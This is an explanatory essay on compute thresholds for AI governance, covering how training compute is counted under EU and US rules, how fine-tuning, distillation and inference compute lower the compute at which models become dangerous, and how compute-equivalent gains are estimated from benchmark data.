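# How post-training enhancements and inference compute lower the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

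## Training compute as a measure of danger, and what happens after pre-training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proposals to limit AI development usually rely on this measure, because the models trained with the most compute have tended to be the most capable. Several groups of researchers want states to agree on a ceiling for the compute used to train any model. Whoever sets that ceiling has to guess how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. But developers keep improving a model after the main training run, and users can improve it further by giving it tools or more time to work. A model trained with relatively little compute can therefore catch up with one trained with far more. This means that models may become dangerous at a lower level of training compute than they would without these improvements,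 but it is hard to measure how much lower.

### What training compute counts, and why it tracks capability

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training exposes the model to a great deal of data and adjusts the parameters little by little to improve its outputs. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure a total, like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work that performs 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep about 5,300 of these chips busy for a week. Training runs differ so widely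 in size that people compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

Most of this computation has usually gone into pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Researchers grade the result by its loss, the amount of error in its predictions on text it has not seen. When they trained models of many sizes they found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided that the dataset and the number of parameters grow in step. These regularities go by the name of scaling laws. For a test score S and training compute C, a rough sketch of what they imply looks like this:

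S = a + b · log₁₀ C

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. If b is 10 and a model with 10²³ FLOP scores 40, then 10²⁴ FLOP should give 50 and 10²⁵ should give 60. The line also gives the compute needed to reach a given score, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a score of 60.

The term a stands for everything other than compute, chiefly the training algorithms and the quality of the data, and the line holds only while these stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, cites the fact that they change as one reason why scaling laws cannot forecast what the whole field will be able to do. If a better method raises the line by ten points, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁵, so the improvement can be measured in units of training compute.

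Abilities also follow the line less closely than loss does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until the skill appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until the answer is exactly right. They may be right, but many uses require an exactly right answer. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and they conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

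People use training compute as a measure of danger anyway, mostly because it can be estimated before a model exists. Nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and a test afterwards may come too late if the model is already dangerous. The compute of a run follows from the planned design and the amount of data, and developers plan it carefully for technical and financial reasons, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Outsiders can check it too, because the company that rents out the chips knows how much work they did without seeing the model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

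Existing law uses compute more cautiously than a cap would. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a first filter, but not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take. A cap relies more heavily on the same crude measure. A badly placed filter leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection, but a cap set too low forbids harmless and useful models, and one set too high allows a dangerous one.

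### Reading a cap as a probability

Danger-onset compute is the least training compute needed to make a model that has a specified dangerous capability under specified conditions of use. The capability might be helping a novice build a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without human help. No one knows the onset for either. MIRI says the same about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and automated AI researchers, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. An analyst can instead give a danger distribution, which shows how likely the onset is to lie in each range of training compute.

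The amount of training compute that counts as dangerous depends on the conditions in the definition. MIRI does not regard the frontier models of 2025 as dangerous in the relevant sense, and some of the models just behind them took about 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A commenter on the same MIRI post thinks it possible that 10²⁰ FLOP, which one modern chip can perform in roughly a day, could be enough to build superintelligence. Both views can be right, because MIRI's concerns models built with the methods available at the time, while the commenter presumably has in mind the best method that anyone might ever find.

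Suppose an assessor's middle guess for the onset is 10²⁶ FLOP, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve over the exponent with a standard deviation of one and a half OOMs. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) The probability that the onset lies below a given cap is then

P(onset < cap) = Φ((log₁₀ cap − 26) / 1.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. Plotted against the exponent of the cap, this makes an S-shaped curve that climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Four points on it are:

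| Cap (FLOP) | Probability that the onset lies below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 9% |
| 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 75% |

By her estimate, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves a one in four chance that a developer who obeys the rule could still build the dangerous model. If she will accept a one in ten chance, that corresponds to a cap of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the curve.

The proposed caps span the whole range of that table. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and don't specify a cap. The other four set a strict cap, a level of training compute above which the agreement would prohibit training.

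The lowest proposed cap on training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, also sets two lower limits, one for post-training and one for monitoring. They expect models below 10²⁴ not to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want a buffer against better algorithms. MIRI still describes the figure as a gamble. The comparison lists Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, although they also cite that figure as a typical ceiling for triggering closer scrutiny, a weaker measure than a ban. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre (2023), both propose 10²⁷. Aguirre chose a number larger than the training compute of any system that existed when he wrote, and he accepts that better algorithms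 may force it down. His limit also covers all the computation behind a model's output, so the four figures do not measure quite the same thing.

The proposed thresholds have not settled over time either. Miotti's earlier draft with Akash Wasil, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, started its moratorium at 10²⁴, a thousand times lower than *A Narrow Path*. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals of the preceding two years and found one prohibition at 2.5 × 10²⁵ and thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Some of this spread reflects politics or how much risk an author will tolerate, but some must come from different beliefs about where danger starts. Those beliefs are hard to compare because nobody gives a probability distribution. Even MIRI, which devoted a separate post to its choice, gives only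 reasons for a low number.

### What happens to a model after pre-training

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Most of what makes the model useful or dangerous comes from later steps, which developers mix and repeat.

Fine-tuning continues training a model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions or technical papers from one field. This changes the model's parameters and makes it better at related tasks.

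Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and changes its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. Developers have used automatic checks to train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer.

Tools and scaffolding don't change a model's parameters. A scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and organises its work into steps. It can let the model search the web or run code, record what failed, and prompt the model to try again.

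Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. With more of it, a user can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but the requests of many users together can use several orders of magnitude more.

These steps can take very little compute for what they add. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet they report that post-training enhancements, the general name for these techniques, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would (0.7 to 1.3 OOMs). Their figures date from May 2024, before reasoning models became common, so they are only a starting point.

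Compute totals alone show little of this. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same Chinese company. The two totals are an eighth of an OOM apart, and no cap yet proposed falls between them. But R1, unlike V3 as first released, works through a problem at length before it answers.

The same pre-training run, with the same FLOP, can therefore lead to a text predictor, a chat assistant, or an agent that spends hours on a task with a code interpreter and a large budget. So the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous has no definite value unless we specify what people may do with the model after pre-training. Training compute is useful as a measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, but some of the enhancements may not exist yet at that point. A company cannot take back a model's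 parameters after publishing them, and a scaffold that somebody writes two years later will still work with them.

Suppose the assessor drew her curve with lightly fine-tuned models in mind, and reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning together turn out to be worth one OOM of training compute. Every point on the curve then moves one OOM lower on the compute scale. The probability that the danger threshold lies below a cap of 10²⁴ rises from 9% to 25%, and for a cap of 10²⁷ it rises from 75% to 91%. But if she assumed a good scaffold and plenty of reasoning time, her curve already includes most of this shift, and moving it again would count the same gain twice.

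To correct a distribution over the training FLOP at which AI becomes dangerous, an analyst has to specify which computation and conditions it covers, estimate the size of each gain from post-training enhancements and inference compute, combine the gains without double counting, and date the result, because methods keep improving. A reader who follows these steps can work out how much risk a proposed cap leaves under a given distribution, and judge whether that distribution stays stable long enough to be useful.

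## Deciding which computation and which conditions the estimate covers

An estimate of training compute depends on which computation the analyst counts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. If one analyst counts only that run and another also counts reinforcement learning, or the training of an earlier model whose parameters the developer reused, their totals for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more. Their estimates of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous can differ by as much.

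### Which operations go into the total

Pre-training is the easy part. Developers usually approximate it as

C ≈ 6 · N · T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes text. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number in use.

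Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pre-training because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for generating and 6 for learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, which brings the figure to 10. A hypothetical model with 10¹¹ parameters, trained on 10¹³ tokens in pre-training and 10¹² in reinforcement learning, would use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and between 8 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, depending on the formula. With either formula, reinforcement learning raises the total by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

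Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training compute, arguing that counting it lacks an empirical basis, is unnecessary and is impractical. The evidence supports the first point, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and nobody has shown that an operation used in fine-tuning adds as much ability as one used earlier. Whether the count is unnecessary depends on the model. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open European language model, gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for all training and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for post-training, or 0.6%, so in that case the choice hardly matters. But a cap that ignored post-training would let developers move as much work as they liked into the uncounted phase, so a distribution meant for setting a cap should include it.

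The compute behind training data is harder to account for. Models now learn from a good deal of text generated by other models, and an analyst could count the compute used to generate that text, the compute used to train the model that generated it, or neither. The choice matters most in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If training took 10²⁶ FLOP for the teacher and 10²⁴ for the student, an analyst could defensibly put the student's total at 10²⁴, or at slightly more than 10²⁶ by including the teacher's training.

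Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on what a developer could already get under the cap. If a ceiling of 10²⁵ had been in force from the start, nobody could have legally trained the teacher, and the student would not exist either. If the teacher already exists and people can use it, the cap doesn't change that, and the relevant figure is the student's 10²⁴. The same reasoning applies to reused weights, since a developer who downloads a published model needs compute only for further training. Many strong models are already public, so an estimate for a future cap should usually leave out their compute and name the models it assumes are available.

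*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for each stage of one model's training but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and the inference used to translate text. An estimate of danger-onset compute can reasonably leave out failed runs, because a developer who copies a known recipe need not repeat them. But the developer would still have to redo the translation or obtain the translated text.

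### How existing law counts

The European Union has the most detailed rules. The AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP refers to cumulative compute, and its preamble mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in the rest. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they settle several of the cases above:

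| Computation | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Training the teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
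| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that produced them, even if that was a hundred times as much. This distinction is hard to justify if the aim is to track capability, but it saves regulators from tracing which earlier models contributed to each new one.

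By convention, all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The estimate may be off by up to 30% in either direction, or about a tenth of an order of magnitude. Further training by the same provider after release counts toward the same model's total, so a model can cross the threshold later.

Another rule applies when a company modifies somebody else's model. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission generally presumes that a modification using more than one third of the original's training compute is a significant change, which creates a new model with a new provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed thresholds of one third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. These help when the company doesn't know how much compute the original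 took.

American policymakers chose a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above it but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the original was already above the same threshold and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ and adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. New York's RAISE Act uses 10²⁶ too.

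None of these laws counts the computation used to run the finished model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked order and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements and found that none of them mentions inference. The two state laws are also written in terms of training. The EU method counts inference only when a developer runs a model to produce private training data. A lab that uses 10²³ FLOP to generate solutions for training must count them, but the same computation isn't counted when a customer generates solutions to use.

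### A worked count: Thomson-1.0-Large

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give an unusually complete count. Their model, Thomson-1.0-Large, is a system for legal, tax and journalistic work that Thomson Reuters developed with Imperial College London and other partners. The team did not pre-train it. They took Qwen3.5-397B, a published model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further. Then they applied the Commission's hardware formula,

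C = N · L · H · U

in which N now stands for the number of chips, L for the running time in seconds, H for each chip's peak speed and U for the share of that peak it reaches on average. Their chips, Nvidia B200s, have a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The first stage kept 128 of them busy for about 1.02 million seconds at 85% of peak, which makes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Stage | Chips | Hours | Share of peak | FLOP |
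|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Judges for stage 1 | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Judges for stage 2 | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

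In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The judges are language models that score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and its judges make up 44% of the total in the Thomson table, while all post-training makes up 0.6% in *EngGPT2*. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the Thomson table counts only the training done after Alibaba's, but the difference is a reason not to assume that post-training compute is always negligible.

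The total also depends heavily on U, which the team measured while training a smaller model and then reused for this estimate. If the team had assumed 30% of peak throughout, the total would have been 2.2 times lower. For the first reinforcement-learning stage, it measured 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points.

The table leaves out three things. The first is a short earlier step that adjusted the model's values, which Chen and colleagues list separately at 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The second is the compute for producing data. The team rephrased some of its training text, which developers normally do with a language model. The third and largest is the original training of Qwen3.5-397B. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model falls well short of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is right for the compute they used themselves. But the Commission's rule on starting weights would seem to add the compute Alibaba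 used, and if that was more than about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would exceed 10²⁵. Under the one-third rule, the test is whether the further training used more than a third of the original's compute, which is true only if Alibaba used less than about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two reinforcement-learning stages alone exceed 10²³ FLOP, the separate post-training limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list for the MIRI researchers' treaty.

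The extra training raised the model's average score over 24 groups of tests from 73.0 to 78.5. Scores rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on multi-step legal work and from 53.0 to 75.3 on work with long documents, but fell from 43.9 to 39.9 on coding. More than a third of the rise in the average comes from one test, political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Without that test, the average rises by 3.7 points. The neutrality score reflects changed values more than greater ability, and the short value-adjustment step had already raised it to 85.3. The team ran the comparison itself, partly on its own benchmarks, so the size of the gain needs outside confirmation.

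The team estimates that the final training run cost less than $450,000, though the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and experiments. For a danger distribution, the smaller figure is more worrying because anyone with the same weights and a good recipe could try something similar.

### Four ways to stay under a line

Thomson's developers had no need to avoid a threshold, but a developer who wanted to avoid one could use the same approach. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that reduce the training compute counted toward a threshold and proposes a correction for each.

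| Technique | Saving they assign | Correction they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A detectable gain above about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15%, ignore it below |
| Model reuse, such as distillation | Up to 10 times (1 OOM) | Cover the new model whenever its teacher is over the line, or lower the line tenfold |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% (0.1 to 0.6 OOMs) | Lower the line to a half or a fifth |
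| Extra inference | About 2 OOMs, and 3 to 4 in mathematics and coding | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from pre-training data, using a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so an improvement counts as real only if loss falls by at least 2%. That requires compute to grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, and the 14.4% increase is rounded up to 15%.

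This calculation shows what 15% more ordinary pre-training would achieve. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can improve a model much more with less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on later tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A dangerous capability may be a narrow skill that a small, specialised dataset can improve. They ignored small amounts of compute for a practical reason. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of the Llama models alone, too many for any regulator to follow. That may justify the rule as law, but an analyst should not assume that fine-tuning with less than 15% of the pre-training compute adds nothing.

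The tenfold saving for model reuse is an upper figure from very mixed results. One distilled model was 40% smaller than its teacher, another took 50 times less compute, and in one set of experiments a student that learned from expert teachers needed about a tenth of the usual training steps. Pistillo and Villalobos treat size, steps and compute as interchangeable, though they are different quantities. If regulators lowered the threshold tenfold for every reused model, they would catch many weak ones. They could avoid estimating the saving by covering every model whose teacher is over the threshold, but they would then have to know about every teacher, including any that a company trained in secret and never released. The Commission's later guidelines left the teacher's training out of the estimate.

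In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and trains the larger one from there. The 76% saving in compute comes from a model for images, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. The Commission's rule on starting weights now adds the small model's compute to the total. The rule doesn't adjust for the saving, which can be much larger than the compute that went into the small model.

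Extra inference compute is the hardest enhancement to include in a training compute estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. They would add this to the model's total, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 1,000 times the usual compute would count as 10²⁶. (In their example, they describe a rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three OOMs, though it is four.) They note that each request becomes more expensive, so developers may not find this an attractive way around a rule. They also note that in mathematics and coding, where the saving is larger, regulators would have to watch hundreds of models trained with as little as 10²³ FLOP. A more basic problem is that the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and a developer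 could not know the total before release.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of their figures come from experiments not designed to measure savings, and they leave out scaffolding. Their corrections are still useful for estimating a distribution over the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, as long as each is applied only once. An analyst can either keep raw FLOP on the axis and shift the curve toward lower compute by the saving, or convert each model's FLOP into the amount needed to train an equally capable model from scratch and leave the curve where it is. Lowering the curve by one order of magnitude for distillation and also multiplying the student's compute by ten counts the same saving twice. For a compute cap, raw FLOP is the better choice, because inspectors can check it without agreeing on the size of a saving.

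### The conditions an estimate has to state

With raw FLOP on the axis, everything that happens to a model outside training belongs in the conditions. The assessor from the previous section, whose middle guess was 10²⁶ FLOP, might write them down like this (the entries are invented):

| Condition | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finishes a month-long AI research project without human help in half of all attempts |
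| Computation counted | Pre-training, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, without failed experiments |
| Starting material | Any weights already public, with their own compute left out |
| Tools and scaffold | Web search, a code interpreter and the best public scaffold |
| Inference budget | 10¹⁸ FLOP per attempt, about an hour on one A100 chip at full speed |
| Elicitation | Ten engineers working for three months |
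| Date | Methods known in October 2026 |

Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, is the condition analysts are most likely to leave vague. Chen and colleagues tested every model with the same prompts, the same harness and comparable settings, and gave a model tools only when the benchmark supplied them. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't measure what a determined team could get out of any one of them. An assessor who relied on such scores would overestimate the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous.

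The entry for starting material can matter even more. A developer who is allowed to start from public weights needs only the further training, which for Thomson was 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If she required training from scratch, she would have to add the original model's compute, which would move the same capability further right on her axis. She could also draw a curve for each case and use the one that matches what the cap would prevent.

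The estimate's date determines which methods and published models it assumes are available. The inference budget has to be a number, because "reasonable use" could mean one attempt or a thousand. By Pistillo and Villalobos's general figure, a thousandfold larger budget would lower a middle guess of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to about 10²⁴.

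## Measuring an enhancement's gain in units of training compute

Once the assessor has written down her conditions, she has to work out how far fine-tuning or a scaffold would lower her estimate of danger-onset compute. Published results rarely give this figure directly, because they report gains in percentage points on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than in FLOP. Points on different benchmarks also aren't equivalent, since ten extra points in competition mathematics may be much harder to get than ten on a multiple-choice quiz. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from an enhancement.

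### The procedure

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the conversion for post-training enhancements in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C and measure its performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
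4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50 on a benchmark, and a scaffold raises its score to 57. If a model without the scaffold needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 57, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The extra compute in step 3 has to go into more ordinary pre-training, not into specialised data. Every model should also be compute-optimal, meaning that its mix of parameters and data reaches a given performance with the least compute. The CEG measures only the benefit of an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues separately estimate the one-time compute for fine-tuning and the extra compute each time the model runs. Two enhancements can therefore both have a CEG of 10 even if one of them makes every answer take a hundred times more compute.

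Steps 1 and 2 are routine tests. Step 3 is harder because usually nobody has trained an ordinary model that scores exactly p*.

### Two ways to find the missing compute

The simpler way is to find a larger model without the enhancement that a smaller model with it can beat. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's is then a lower bound on the CEG. For example, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by continuing to train three sizes of PaLM, a Google language model, on web pages and scientific papers cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a set of 12,000 school problems, the smallest Minerva (8 billion parameters) scored 14.1%, while the largest PaLM (540 billion) scored 8.8%. The larger model had taken about 67 times as much compute, so the CEG is above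 67.

This bound requires no assumption about how scores grow with compute, but it can't exceed the ratio of training compute between the largest and smallest models available. For the PaLM models, that ratio is about 67. If the enhanced smaller model falls just short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues treat the ratio between the two as a rough estimate of the gain. When several pairs qualify, they keep the highest ratio. That is reasonable if the gain is the same at every model size, but otherwise the result reflects the size at which the enhancement works best.

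The other way is to fit a curve to ordinary models of at least three sizes and read C′ off it. With the straight line used earlier, S = a + b · log₁₀ C, the gain is

log₁₀ CEG = (p* − p) / b

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0% and 100%, because benchmark scores usually follow that shape as compute grows. If k is the steepness of the curve, the gain becomes

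log₁₀ CEG = [L(p*) − L(p)] / k, where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the reasoning model o1, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the ratio was about 9.

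### A fit worked through

One of the clearest examples uses data from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had a model write many solutions to each MATH problem. A second model, the verifier, rated the solutions, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. Verifiers are usually trained with outcome supervision, which labels each solution by whether its final answer is right and so rewards solutions that are right by luck. In process supervision, people mark every step as right or wrong, and the verifier learns to judge the steps.

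The team built its best verifiers from GPT-4 and used about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. It repeated the comparison on small models that had taken roughly 200 times less pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues used three scores from these experiments:

| Model | Verifier training | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Outcome | 52% |
| Small | Process | 60% |
| Large | Outcome | 72% |

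Multiplying the compute by 200 raised the score by 20 points. Since log₁₀ 200 is 2.3, the slope b is 20 / 2.3, or 8.7 points per OOM. Process supervision added 8 points, which is 8 / 8.7 = 0.92 OOMs. In one line,

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

If the same gain applied to the assessor's dangerous capability, her middle guess would fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The arithmetic is correct, but the line is drawn through only two points, so it can't show whether the relationship is linear. The CEG also grows exponentially with the score gain, so small errors in the gain change it a lot. A gain of 6 points would make the CEG 5, and a gain of 10 would make it 14. Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 problems, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. An error in the compute matters less. If the small models had taken 400 times less compute, the CEG would be 11.

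The 20 points also reflect more than compute. To save money, the team used the large process verifier to label the training data for the small verifiers, while the large outcome verifier learned from checks of final answers. Some of the small models' gain therefore comes from a model with 200 times their compute, a form of the teacher problem described in the previous section. A developer could avoid the teacher by paying people to label the data. At the large scale, where people did label the data, the process verifier reached 78%, 6 points above the outcome verifier, which would make the CEG about 5 if the line continued upward. However, the two large verifiers' training sets weren't comparable.

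### A fit that fails

Minerva's developers also tried majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times (256 times on MATH for the smaller models) and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the three PaLM scores to estimate the combined gain from the extra training and the voting. The last column of the table comes from fitting a sigmoid to the same scores.

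| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B with voting | CEG, straight line | CEG, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 1,200,000 | 1,000 |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science) | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2,400 | 200 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 6 | 11 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 22.0% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% | 12 | 13 |

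The figure for MATH is as high as 1,200,000 because PaLM's score rose only 7.3 points with 67 times more compute, or 4 points per order of magnitude (OOM). Minerva 8B with voting scored 23.9 points above PaLM 8B, and 23.9 / 4 is about 6 OOMs. On GSM8k the same PaLM models gained 29 points per OOM, so a similar jump of 24.3 points is worth less than one OOM. The difference between 6 for GSM8k and 1,200,000 for MATH therefore comes mostly from how little ordinary training improved PaLM's MATH score.

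(Davidson and colleagues name the 62B model as their baseline for the two easier tests, but their figures of 6 and 12 match the published scores only with the 8B model as the starting point. From the 62B model the line gives about 21 and 16.)

If the assessor applied the MATH figure to her guess of 10²⁶ FLOP, the danger would start at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 chip could perform in three days. Davidson and colleagues call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line fit. Fitting a sigmoid instead lowers the figure by three OOMs, because a sigmoid allows for scores that rise slowly near zero and then speed up. We can't tell from three scores below 10% whether PaLM's scores would have followed that pattern.

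One can also estimate the gain from how little compute Minerva would need to match the largest PaLM. A line through the scores of the 8B and 62B versions of Minerva with voting, 25.4% and 43.4%, falls to PaLM 540B's 8.8% at about a sixth of the 8B model's compute. PaLM 540B took 67 times the compute of the 8B model, so the gain by this method is about 400. This estimate extrapolates by less than one OOM, while the original extrapolates about four OOMs beyond the largest PaLM. It is also closer to what a danger distribution requires, which is the smallest training run that reaches a fixed level of ability.

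### Errors and the direction in which they push

A flat baseline makes the CEG too high, and a hard test is not the only possible cause. The largest PaLM had seen too little data for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have, and comparisons with it overstate an enhancement's gain. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from prompting models to reason step by step on another family of models, which they expected to be better trained. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on most of the tests, compared with about 9 on some tests with PaLM. The fit can also make the CEG too low. In one of the new tests, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the CEG came out at 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute.

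Published CEGs are biased upward. Researchers who invent an enhancement tend to test it on tasks where it helps, and they are more likely to include larger models without the enhancement when the comparison favors their work. Tests also cover a narrow range of tasks, and an enhancement's CEG can vary by task. For instance, the extra training for Thomson-1.0-Large would have a CEG above 1 for legal work and below 1 for coding.

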